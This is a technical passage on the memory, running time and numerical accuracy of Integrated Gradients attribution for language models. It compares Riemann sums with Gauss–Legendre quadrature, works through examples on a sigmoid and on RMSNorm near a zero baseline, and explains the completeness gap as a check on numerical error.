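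Tiling saves more memory on longer inputs. At 1,000 tokens, it saves 2 to 5 GB per step in the example, depending on whether dropout is on. At 5,000 tokens, the attention matrices would take 51 to 128 GB for a single step, compared with 22 GB for all other activations. Smaller batches can't reduce this further, because a batch must contain at least one step. Liang and colleagues use tiling for DeltaTrace and recompute one layer at a time. Their storage grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the arithmetic in the attention layers still grows with its square.

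### 4-bit weights

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the example's weights from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB. The activations stay in 16 bits and take as much space as before. The number of multiplications doesn't change either, but the software takes time to unpack each weight matrix to 16 bits before using it. Rounding the weights also changes the model slightly, so the scores explain the predictions of the 4-bit version.

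IG can run out of GPU memory even when the model's weights are stored in 4 bits. One user tried Captum's Llama 2 example, which loads the model in 4 bits, on a GeForce RTX 3050 with 8 GB. The model loaded and the first parts of the example ran, but the program failed when it began computing IG. PyTorch had already allocated 7.34 of the card's 7.78 GiB, and the program tried to allocate another 136 MiB when only 19 MiB was free.

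The error occurred in the forward pass, during multiplication by one of the MLP's 4-bit matrices. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, such a matrix has 5,120 × 13,824 entries and takes 135 MiB when unpacked, so the card probably had no room for this temporary copy. At half a byte each, 13 billion weights take 6.5 GB, not counting the scaling factors and the parts of the model that stay in 16 bits. This left almost no memory for activations, so smaller batches could have freed at most a few hundred megabytes.

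### Several GPUs

If a model is too large for one GPU, the software can divide each weight matrix among several, which is called tensor parallelism. Each GPU does part of every multiplication, and the GPUs exchange results several times per layer. Basic tensor parallelism leaves full copies of some activations on every GPU, so with eight GPUs the 34 bytes fall only to 13 per GPU. Korthikanti and colleagues reduced them to 4.25, an eighth of the original, by also dividing the tokens among the GPUs in the parts of the layer that had produced the copies.

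Alternatively, the first GPU can hold the first group of layers, the second GPU the next group, and so on. This requires less communication, but if the steps run one after another, only one GPU works at a time. To keep them all busy, the software must start new steps on the first GPU while later GPUs are still processing earlier ones, so the first GPU has to store the activations of several steps at once.

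Neither arrangement changes the total arithmetic. When the model does fit on one GPU, it is simpler to put a complete copy on each GPU and give each copy some of the steps. The steps don't depend on each other, so the GPUs only need to communicate at the end, to add up their gradients. Five GPUs finish in about a fifth of the time and use about the same number of GPU-hours.

The table sets out the effects for the example with 50 steps and a 1,000-token prompt:

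| Change | Effect on memory | Effect on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Run 10 steps at a time | Activations fall from 223 to 45 GB | None |
| Compute logits at the last position only | Logits fall from 12.8 GB to 13 MB | About 7 percent less |
| Freeze the weights | Activations fall from 4.5 to about 2.5 GB per step | None, or a third less if the software was computing weight gradients |
| Use memory-efficient attention | Saves 2 to 5 GB per step | Slightly more |
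| Recompute every layer | Activations fall from 4.5 to 0.4 GB per step | 50 percent more |
| Store weights in 4 bits | Weights fall from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB | Same multiplications, plus unpacking |
| Split the model over several GPUs | Each GPU holds a share | None, but the GPUs must communicate |

Memory-saving measures can make a very large difference. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, measured the memory used by IGOS++, a method that uses gradients to find the parts of an image that matter for an answer. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, IGOS++ used 93.9 GB in its original form and 18.9 GB after they configured it to save memory. Their own search method, which uses only forward passes, used 13.4 GB, roughly the size of the weights.

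### What sets the running time

Once a run fits in memory, a simple estimate gives its duration:

$$\text{time}\approx\frac{\text{total FLOPs}}{\text{peak FLOPs per second}\times\text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of the GPU's peak speed that a program achieves. An A100 can perform 312 × 10¹² FLOPs per second in 16-bit precision. Korthikanti and colleagues reached between 42 and 56 percent of that speed when training models with 22 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They had optimised their software heavily, and an attribution library may do much worse. For the 8-billion-parameter example on one A100, the estimates are:

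| Computation | At 50% utilisation | At 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| IG, summed target | 11 seconds | 56 seconds |
| IG, full table, shared forward passes | 9 minutes | 45 minutes |
| IG, full table, separate runs | 18 minutes | 90 minutes |

Recomputing every layer would raise the first figure from 11 to 17 seconds. For a 5,000-token answer, a full table with separate runs would take about 50 hours even at 50 percent utilisation, so Pan and colleagues' estimate of over 10 hours is plausible.

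Utilisation depends on how many tokens the GPU processes together. For each pass, the GPU must read all the weights from memory, and an A100 reads about 2 × 10¹² bytes per second. It could perform about 150 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and contributes two FLOPs per token in a forward pass, so the arithmetic units are idle for part of any pass over fewer than about 150 tokens.

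Batching the steps saves the most time for short prompts. With a 20-token prompt, running seven or eight steps together takes hardly longer than running one, and all 50 fit easily in memory because each needs only about 0.09 GB for activations. With a 1,000-token prompt, a single step is already large enough to keep the GPU busy, so batching saves much less time. Long prompts can force a user into small batches because they need more memory per step, but small batches also slow long prompts down the least.

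IG compares better with text generation in seconds than in FLOPs, because generation spends most of its time reading weights from memory. For each new token, the GPU reads all 16 GB of weights, which takes about 8 milliseconds on an A100. Processing the prompt and generating 100 tokens takes about 0.9 seconds. IG with a summed target needs 100 times as many FLOPs as generation, but at 50 percent utilisation it takes only about 12 times as long. This advantage shrinks on a busy server that generates text for many users at once, because each read of the weights serves all of them.

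### Measured runs on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, timed Captum's IG on three models that they had trained to classify short texts, such as product reviews of 15 to 100 tokens. They used L40 GPUs and 32-bit numbers, which double the size of the weights. For comparison, the table includes the peak memory of their own method, which needs a single forward pass:

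| Model | IG, peak memory | Forward pass only, peak memory | IG, time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 14–15 GB | 13 GB | 6–9 seconds |
| Qwen3 4B | 18 GB | 16 GB | 6–11 seconds |
| Mistral 7B | 28–30 GB | 28 GB | 11–17 seconds |

IG added at most about 2 GB of memory, so the weights made up nearly all of the total. The activation formula gives about 0.9 GB for one step on a 100-token text in a 7-billion-parameter model at 32 bits, so the small increase suggests that the steps ran one or two at a time. GradientSHAP, a related method that averages gradients at randomly chosen points, used more memory but ran faster, taking 40 to 45 GB and 2 to 4 seconds per text on Qwen3 4B. Joshi and colleagues give no result for GradientSHAP on Mistral 7B, where it may well have needed more than the L40's 48 GB.

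Running times were similar for film reviews. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that IG took an average of 6.5 seconds per review on Llama-3.1 8B and 9.1 seconds on Mistral 7B. At these speeds, a few hundred texts take under an hour, and a million take about 1,800 to 2,500 GPU-hours if each run occupies one GPU.

Gradients can take up most of the memory when inputs or batches are larger. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that gradient runs on translation models of up to 9 billion parameters used more memory than plain evaluation, even with smaller batches.

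### A study in which one gradient took longer than twenty

The largest published totals come from neuroscience. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) examines which words in a story help a language model predict the brain activity of people reading it. The main data are brain scans of eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers trained a linear model to predict each scan from a language model's activations, then attributed the prediction error to the words in the text. They used gradient × input, IG with 20 steps, and a version of SmoothGrad that averages five-step IG over five noisy copies of the input.

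All the experiments ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Gradient × input took 1,890 hours in total, SmoothGrad 1,301 and IG 1,148. These totals seem contradictory, because IG computed 20 gradients for every one that gradient × input computed.

The totals differ mostly because they cover different experiments. The 1,890 hours cover the Harry Potter data (1,140 hours), a second set of scans from people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* (730 hours) and an experiment with shorter contexts (20 hours). The 1,148 hours for IG cover only the Harry Potter data. Gradient × input was also run on one more model, which added 16 hours.

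Even on the same data, the two methods took almost equally long overall, and the times for individual models follow no clear pattern. For Llama-3.2 1B, IG took 326 hours and gradient × input took 38. For Gemma 2B, IG took less than 4 hours and gradient × input took 208. The number of gradients can't explain the second result. Batch sizes, code changes or other programs running on the same machine might, but the published settings aren't enough to tell. These hours show how much time the project used, but they are a poor guide to the methods' relative speed.

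The same researchers also attributed the models' next-word predictions on the Harry Potter text, a simpler task with fewer stages. For the seven models tested with both methods, IG took between 1.3 and 27 times as long as gradient × input, with total running times of 19.6 and 2.8 hours. Three of the seven ratios were between 25 and 27, not far above the 20 expected from the step count.

Attribution took far longer for brain prediction than for next-word prediction because brain prediction had many more targets. The prediction error differs for each of the eight readers, and the researchers repeated the analysis for three layers of each model. A next-word prediction is the same for all readers, so it needs only one attribution.

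The memory figures also need caution. On the Harry Potter data, Proietti and colleagues report peak memory of 2.5 to 3 GB for IG, including 3 GB for Gemma 7B, whose weights alone take more than 14 GB at 16-bit precision. The measurement must have left out the weights or much of the model. On the Moth data, gradient × input peaked at 28 to 29 GB for all models, whether they had 1 or 7 billion parameters.

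### Models with 70 billion parameters and more

Detailed measurements of IG on larger models are hard to find, but the formulas give an estimate of the memory required. A model with the shape of Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Its weights take 140 GB in 16 bits, and one step on a 1,000-token prompt adds about 22 GB of activations, so the run needs three 80 GB GPUs. If the software recomputes each layer, the activations shrink to less than 2 GB and two GPUs are just enough. With 4-bit weights, the run fits on one GPU.

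At 50 steps, explaining one output token takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 90 seconds of A100 time at 50 percent utilisation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* tests IG and other methods on Llama-3.1 70B, so researchers do run IG at this size.

The closest measurements above 70 billion parameters are for training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples influenced a model's output. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents gradient-based software for this and tests it on Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters, using 512-token texts and four H200 GPUs. The largest model's weights take about 220 GB in 16 bits, out of the GPUs' combined 564 GB. Training-data attribution needs gradients with respect to the weights, which IG can skip, so hardware that can run it at this size should also have enough memory to run IG one step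 at a time.

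## Riemann sums and Gauss–Legendre quadrature

Compute and running time both grow in proportion to n, the number of steps. How accurate the scores are for a given n depends on where the steps lie on the path and how much each one counts. A quadrature rule specifies both. If f(α) is the integrand, every rule in this section has the form

$$\int_0^1 f(\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,f(\alpha_k)$$

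with n points $\alpha_k$ and n weights $w_k$. The same points and weights serve every coordinate of every token in the prompt.

All the rules require the same computation per step, because a gradient takes the same work at any point and the weights only multiply the gradients afterwards. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that changing only the weights in its IG sum may noticeably improve the result. Switching to a better rule therefore adds no computation for the same number of steps, though which rule is better depends on the network.

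### Evenly spaced points

Riemann sums, the oldest rules, cut the path into equal intervals and treat the integrand as constant on each. Each sum uses the value at the left end, the right end or the middle of every interval. The trapezoid rule instead joins neighbouring values with straight lines. In the table, M₁ and M₂ are the largest absolute values of the first and second derivatives of f on the path.

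| Rule | Points | Weights | Error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1/n, …, (n−1)/n | 1/n | M₁/(2n) |
| Right | 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 | 1/n | M₁/(2n) |
| Midpoint | 1/(2n), 3/(2n), …, (2n−1)/(2n) | 1/n | M₂/(24n²) |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/(n−1), …, 1 | 1/(n−1), half that at both ends | M₂/(12(n−1)²) |

The first bound follows from an argument in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024). Within an interval of width 1/n, the integrand differs from its value at the left end by roughly its slope times the distance from that end. Integrating this difference over the interval gives an error of half the slope times 1/n², so n intervals give half the slope times 1/n. With the midpoint rule, the differences due to slope cancel on either side of the midpoint, so only the integrand's curvature causes an error. Doubling the number of steps halves the bound for the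 left and right rules and quarters it for the midpoint rule.

The trapezoid bound often appears as C/(12N²), with N intervals instead of n points. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which applies IG to a model's weights to decide which parts of it to fine-tune most, uses this form but evaluates only a random sample of M interior points, which adds an error proportional to 1/√M. Random sampling alone converges slowly along one line, because cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many points. It makes more sense when a method also has to average over many baselines. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to explain the uncertainty of two language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. It takes 512 random samples per question for a 3-billion-parameter model and three sets of 1,024 for Llama-2 7B.

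### Gauss–Legendre points

Evenly spaced rules choose only the weights. Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses the points as well. Textbooks define it on the interval from −1 to 1, where the points $t_k$ are the roots of the Legendre polynomial of degree n, and tables or standard software supply the matching weights $\omega_k$. For IG, the interval has to run from 0 to 1, so

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1+t_k}{2},\qquad w_k=\frac{\omega_k}{2}$$

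Seldon's *approximation methods*, a documentation page for an explanation library called Alibi, describes the same rescaling of the values that NumPy returns. For n = 5, the points and weights are:

| Point α | 0.0469 | 0.2308 | 0.5000 | 0.7692 | 0.9531 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1185 | 0.2393 | 0.2844 | 0.2393 | 0.1185 |

The points crowd towards both ends of the path and have smaller weights there.

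With n points, the rule gives the exact integral of every polynomial of degree 2n − 1 or less. The proof depends on one property of the Legendre polynomial $P_n$, here shifted to the interval from 0 to 1: the integral of $P_n$ times any polynomial of lower degree is zero. Let p be a polynomial of degree at most 2n − 1, and divide it by $P_n$:

$$p(\alpha)=q(\alpha)\,P_n(\alpha)+r(\alpha)$$

Both the quotient q and the remainder r have degree at most n − 1. The integral of $qP_n$ is zero, so p and r have the same integral. $P_n$ is zero at the n points, so p and r are equal there and the rule gives the same result for both. The n weights solve n equations that make the rule exact for every polynomial of degree at most n − 1. This includes r, so the rule is also exact for p. It is not exact for every polynomial of degree 2n, because $P_n^2$ has a positive integral but is zero at all n points.

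The two-point Gauss–Legendre rule on [0, 1] uses points at 0.2113 and 0.7887, each with weight ½. For α³, whose integral is 0.25, it gives (0.0094 + 0.4906)/2 = 0.25. A right Riemann sum with two steps gives (0.125 + 1)/2 = 0.5625.

For an integrand that is not a polynomial, *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) states the usual bound, which on the interval from 0 to 1 becomes

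$$|\text{error}|\le\frac{(n!)^4}{(2n+1)\,\big((2n)!\big)^3}\;\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\big|f^{(2n)}(\alpha)\big|$$

The factorials make the fraction tiny. At n = 5 it is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, but it multiplies the integrand's tenth derivative, which can be enormous when a network's output changes abruptly.

In *Exactness of quadrature formulas*, Trefethen (2021) warns against judging rules by the polynomials they integrate exactly. The Newton–Cotes formula with 30 evenly spaced points is exact up to degree 29, yet for the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1 it gives −21.8, but the integral is about 0.55. Its weights grow very large and alternate in sign. Gauss–Legendre weights are all positive, which guarantees that the rule converges for every continuous integrand. The convergence is exponential if the integrand is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point.

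How fast the error shrinks depends on the integrand's singularities, the places in the complex plane where it is not analytic. Johansson and Mezzarobba (2018), in *Fast and rigorous arbitrary-precision computation of Gauss-Legendre quadrature nodes and weights*, note that the rule is close to the best possible when the singularities lie far from the path. They add that the points and weights are inconvenient to compute. This hardly matters for IG, because the points and weights do not depend on the model or the prompt, and Trefethen reports that modern algorithms find even millions of them in a fraction of a second.

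A practical drawback of Gauss–Legendre quadrature is that its points move when n changes. Increasing n from 50 to 100 therefore requires 100 new gradients, while a right Riemann sum can reuse the first 50 and needs only 50 more.

### Five steps on a sigmoid

Take a target that changes along the path as

$$F(\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(\alpha-0.15)}}$$

It rises from 0.047 at the baseline to almost exactly 1 at the input, a change of 0.953. Most of the rise is near α = 0.15, where the slope peaks at 5.

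The right rule with five steps uses the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which are 3.932, 0.133, 0.002 and two values very close to zero. Their average is 0.814. The slopes at the five Gauss–Legendre points are 2.003, 2.767, 0.018 and two values close to zero. Multiplied by their weights, they sum to 0.905 (0.237 + 0.662 + 0.005, with each term rounded). The right rule is about 15 percent too low and Gauss–Legendre about 5 percent.

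The same calculation for all five rules, with more steps, gives:

| Rule | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Right | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.927 |
| Midpoint | 0.971 | 0.961 | 0.954 |
| Trapezoid | 0.642 | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.905 | 0.958 | 0.953 |

With five steps, the midpoint rule happens to be the most accurate, and the trapezoid rule is the worst because the peak falls between its points at 0 and 0.25. By 20 steps, Gauss–Legendre agrees with the true change to four decimal places, while the right rule is still almost 3 percent too low. The left and right rules improve slowly because the integrand is much larger at the baseline (0.90) than at the input (close to zero), and only the left rule includes the baseline value.

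The error bounds are too loose to be of much use here. For five steps of the right rule, the bound is 3.8 and the actual error is 0.14. For five Gauss–Legendre points, the bound is about 7,000 and the actual error is 0.05. The singularities are a better guide. The ones nearest the path are at 0.15 ± 0.157i, so each extra Gauss–Legendre point eventually divides the error by about 2.2.

Replacing 20 with 200 makes the sigmoid ten times as steep. Its output still changes by practically 1 along the path, but nearly all of the change happens within a few hundredths of the path. With five points, the right rule estimates the change as 0.002 and Gauss–Legendre as 0.000005, because both miss the gradient's peak. Adding points to Gauss–Legendre helps slowly. The singularities are now ten times as close to the path, so each extra point eventually divides the error by only 1.09. If the peak moves from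 0.15 to 0.2, it falls on one of the right rule's five points, and that rule's estimate jumps to 10.

No quadrature rule can recover a peak that lies between its sample points. Adding steps fixes this, and the estimate improves suddenly. For the steep sigmoid centred on 0.15, the right Riemann sum gives 0.86 with 50 steps and 1.002 with 100.

### A comparison on BERT and RoBERTa

In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) compared Riemann sums with Gauss–Legendre quadrature on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These language models date from 2018 and 2019 and have 110 to 561 million parameters. The researchers had trained them to classify texts from AG News (four news topics), 20 News (20 topics) and SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment). For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they drew 100 test texts at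 random.

They used a maximum-entropy baseline instead of a zero baseline. This is the vector for which the model's output was spread most evenly over the classes. They measured the error as the completeness gap divided by the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

Riemann sums had consistently lower average errors than Gauss–Legendre quadrature, so Makino and colleagues reported the remaining results for Riemann sums only. For BERT-large on AG News, more than 60 of the 100 texts came within 5 percent by 100 steps, according to the body of the paper (the histogram's caption gives "nearly 60%"), and 98 did so by 1,000 steps. Results for the other combinations of model and dataset were similar. In each of the 12 combinations, 95 to 100 texts came within 5 percent by 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,186 out of 1,200.

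These counts can understate the steps needed to keep the error low, because they record the first number of steps at which the error fell below 5 percent, and it could rise again with more steps. When Makino and colleagues used the same number of steps for every text, several errors exceeded 100 percent above 1,000 steps, and some exceeded 700 percent at 5,000.

They traced the irregularity to the shape of the integrand, which for most texts was near zero along most of the path and large in a few narrow places that differed from text to text. In one case, the error was largest with 270 steps, none of which landed on a large gradient, and smallest with 870, where one did. The steep sigmoid behaves the same way. If no point lands on its peak, the error is about 100 percent, and a point that lands on a very narrow peak can produce a much larger error.

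Even so, a 700 percent error at 5,000 steps is hard to explain with a single peak. Each point has a weight of 1/5,000, so the peak would have to be only about 1/40,000 of the path wide. A small denominator may be part of the explanation, because a modest gap becomes a huge percentage when the outputs at the input and the baseline are nearly equal. Makino and colleagues give only relative errors, so their results do not show whether this happened.

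The comparison of rules is harder to interpret, because the formulas printed in the appendix are not the standard ones. The usual Gauss–Legendre formula for IG, which *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* also gives, is

$$\frac{x_i-x'_i}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\omega_k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\tfrac{t_k+1}{2}\,(x-x')\Big)$$

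In the same notation, Makino and colleagues print

$$\frac{x_i-x'_i}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\omega_k\big(\tfrac{t_k}{2}+\tfrac12-x'\big)\Big)$$

The formula wrongly puts the weights inside the brackets, where they shift the points instead of weighting the gradients, and it omits the input x from the brackets. A program that followed it would evaluate the model at points off the path and add the gradients without weights, so a constant gradient would come out n/2 times too large.

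The printed Riemann sum has a smaller fault. It has n + 1 terms, from k = 0 to n, but gives each a weight of 1/n. For a constant integrand, the result is 10 percent too high with 10 steps and 1 percent too high with 100. Elsewhere, Makino and colleagues say that they used "the correct Riemann sum", which probably means the right Riemann sum, as opposed to the left.

Both faults may be misprints. Makino and colleagues mention that Captum implements the two methods. If they ran Captum's code, the printed formulas had no effect on the results, but if they wrote their own code, the comparison may be worthless.

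The ranking could also be correct. According to Trefethen, Gauss–Legendre points are sparser than evenly spaced ones in the middle of the interval, by a factor of about π/2, so they can more easily miss a narrow peak there. With 50 steps, the right rule gives between 0.86 and 1.14 for the steep sigmoid, depending on where the peak lies relative to the points. Gauss–Legendre gives between about 0.5 and 1.6 if the peak is near the middle of the path, and needs about 79 steps to match the right rule. So for integrands as spiky as those Makino and colleagues describe, evenly spaced points can be the better choice until there are enough steps to resolve the peaks. Beyond that, Gauss–Legendre should be more accurate.

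### Other networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, had an advantage over most researchers, because they knew the exact IG scores. They studied three image classifiers built from ReLUs. Along a straight line, such a network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient is constant on each piece. Their algorithm finds all the pieces, between about 2,600 and 14,000 per image on average, and adds them up. They then counted how many evenly spaced samples each rule needed to come within 5 percent of the exact scores:

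| Network | Left | Right | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur noticed "lucky guess" cases, in which 5 samples were very accurate but 4 or 6 were not, so they required the error to stay below 5 percent for up to five more samples, a stricter test than Makino and colleagues applied. The trapezoid rule needed 20 to 40 percent fewer samples per image on average, but in every network it was less accurate than the left and right rules for some images. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not test Gauss–Legendre quadrature. Its exponential convergence would not apply to these networks, because their gradients jump from one piece to the next.

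Gauss–Legendre quadrature can be extremely accurate on smooth networks. The graph neural network in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* contains only polynomial operations. With four blocks, its integrand has degree at most 15, so eight Gauss–Legendre points integrate it exactly. In the experiments, eight points reduced the error to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, while standard IG, the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule still had visible errors.

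*Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) used the method on another graph model, which connects proteins, without making the whole network polynomial. In four recorded cases, with 32 points the completeness error was between about 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, and with 64 points it was 3 × 10⁻⁸. These results differ greatly from what Makino and colleagues found on BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests that the difference comes more from the integrand than from the quadrature rule.

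Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of rules on text generators. The closest experiment, in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), varied only the number of steps, from 100 to 1,500, on Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The completeness gap levelled off at about 500 steps for the first three. Qwen's was more variable and shrank more slowly, and the study used 1,000 steps for it. Modern generators use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, which should favour Gauss–Legendre quadrature as the number of steps grows, but these step counts suggest that their integrands can also have narrow peaks.

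### A zero baseline and normalised embeddings

One possible peak follows from the architecture and can be calculated in advance. Many language models rescale each token's vector before the first attention layer. *CWM* names Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B among the models that use RMSNorm, a method introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared coordinate, so that all vectors have about the same scale. It then multiplies the coordinates by learned factors, which don't affect the argument.

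Let m be the mean square of a token's embedding x. Software adds a small constant ε to m, typically 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, to avoid dividing by zero. On a path from a zero baseline, the embedding at position α is αx and its mean square is α²m. After normalisation it becomes

$$u(\alpha)=\frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 m+\varepsilon}}$$

If α²m is much larger than ε, the two αs cancel and u is simply x/√m, whatever the value of α. Halving the embedding makes no difference to what the attention layer receives. If α²m is much smaller than ε, then u is αx/√ε, which grows in proportion to α. The change from one regime to the other takes place around

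$$a=\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$$

The token's normalised vector reaches 71 percent of its full length at α = a and 99.5 percent at α = 10a. It therefore changes rapidly in a short stretch next to the baseline and hardly at all over the rest of the path.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) derives the same two regimes to explain why tokens with tiny embeddings cause trouble in training. It places the boundary at a vector length of about √(εd), where d is the number of coordinates. This is the same condition as α²m = ε.

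To see what this does to the integral, write r(α) for the length of u as a fraction of x/√m. Its slope is

$$r'(\alpha)=\frac{1}{a}\left(1+\frac{\alpha^2}{a^2}\right)^{-3/2}$$

which starts at 1/a and falls off as a²/α³. If the target depended on the embedding only through r, the integrand would have a spike of height proportional to 1/a at the baseline.

The width of the spike depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose that ε is 10⁻⁵. If the root mean square of the coordinates is 0.02, then a is 0.16, and 50 steps of any of the rules resolve the rise, although the right rule is still about 6 percent too low. If the root mean square is 1, then a is 0.003. In that case, the right rule's first step, at 0.02, is already far beyond the spike. For a target equal to r, which changes by 1 along the path, 50 steps give:

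| Rule | Smallest α | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 6.35 |
| Right | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Midpoint | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Trapezoid | 0 | 3.25 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.0006 | 0.996 |

These values are calculated from the formula for r′, not measured on a model. The left and trapezoid rules have a point exactly at the top of the spike and weight it by a whole or half interval, respectively, while the right and midpoint rules largely miss the spike. Gauss–Legendre has two points below 0.003 and a third at 0.007, all with small weights. The situation is reversed in the middle of the path. The first Gauss–Legendre point is about 1.45/n² from the baseline, so placing a point within a distance a of the baseline takes only about 1.2/√a steps, compared with about 1/a for the right rule. For a = 0.003, that is about 21 steps compared with over 300. If ε is 10⁻⁶, the spike is narrower and 50 Gauss–Legendre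 points overestimate the change by about 8 percent.

*LibraGrad* (2024) proves a related result for LayerNorm, a normalisation method that also subtracts the mean. With a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, a right Riemann sum of IG through a LayerNorm tends to zero as ε does. The paper's conclusion that IG is not viable for this operation is too strong for a real model, where ε is fixed and the user can add steps or move them closer to the baseline. But the proof explains the 0.03 in the table.

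The calculation leaves out the skip connection. In most transformers, the first layer adds its output to the unnormalised embedding. At position α, the sum is αx plus an output that, beyond the first few multiples of a, no longer depends on α. The later layers therefore receive a mixture whose proportions change along the whole path. The spike's share of the target's total change depends on the model and has to be measured.

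Liu and colleagues measured large gradients near the zero baseline in LLaMA-3.2, which partly fit this account. They attribute these gradients to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the first few tokens, which would explain why the gradients were concentrated on those tokens. Normalisation also helps explain their size. *Spike No More* (2023) notes that the derivative of RMSNorm is inversely proportional to the scale of its input, so at α = 0.01 it can be up to 100 times as large as at the real input.

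Most of that increase should cancel in ordinary IG scores. The path from a zero baseline changes only the length of the embedding vector, and the derivative is almost zero for changes in length, though large for changes in direction. The large coordinate-wise terms therefore have opposite signs and nearly sum to zero within each token. They do not cancel in the Euclidean lengths that Liu and colleagues use as scores, so those scores may exaggerate the influence of the region near the baseline.

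Normalisation also weakens the original argument for a zero baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended it for text because they expected training to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector would represent no importance. Length matters much less in a model that normalises its embeddings first. Using another token's embedding as the baseline avoids the spike, provided that embedding is not itself close to zero. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, the shortest vector on the line between them still has 71 percent of their length, which is too long for ε to matter.

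## The completeness gap as a check on numerical error

For a toy function, a formula gives the exact integral, so finding a quadrature rule's error takes one subtraction. Nobody knows the exact IG scores of a language model, but completeness fixes their sum at F(x) − F(x′), which takes two forward passes to compute. The absolute completeness gap G is the amount by which the computed scores miss that sum, and the relative gap is G as a share of the change in output:

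$$G=\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{S}\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i-\big(F(x)-F(x')\big)\Big|\qquad\qquad G_{\text{rel}}=\frac{G}{|F(x)-F(x')|}$$

The hat marks a computed score. Captum reports the signed difference as the convergence delta, and the sign shows whether the scores add up to too much or too little.

The two forward passes take about as much arithmetic as one step of IG, so the check adds about 2 percent to a 50-step run. If the software keeps the outputs from the ends of the path, the check needs only one extra pass with a right Riemann sum and none with the trapezoid rule. Two passes can also check every row of the full table if all rows share a baseline.

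The usual limit for the relative gap is 5 percent. It comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who based their suggestion of 20 to 300 steps on it and advised users to add steps if the scores did not add up to the change in output. Others, including Makino and colleagues, later used it as the threshold for passing. The limit is loose for long prompts. If 1,000 tokens share the change in output, 5 percent of the total is 50 times the average token's score, so a gap within the limit can be larger than most of the individual scores.

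### One integral out of millions

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, IG approximates about 4.1 million integrals, one for each coordinate. The gap measures the error of a single integral, that of their sum. To see this, let g(α) again be the target at position α on the line, and add up the computed scores for a rule with points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S}\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-x'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\Big|_{\alpha_k}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,g'(\alpha_k)$$

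The inner sum is the slope g′, whose exact integral is the change in output, so

$$G=\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,g'(\alpha_k)-\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha\Big|$$

The right-hand side is the quadrature error for the scalar function g′. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proves this for the right Riemann sum, and the argument works for any quadrature rule that uses the same points and weights for every coordinate.

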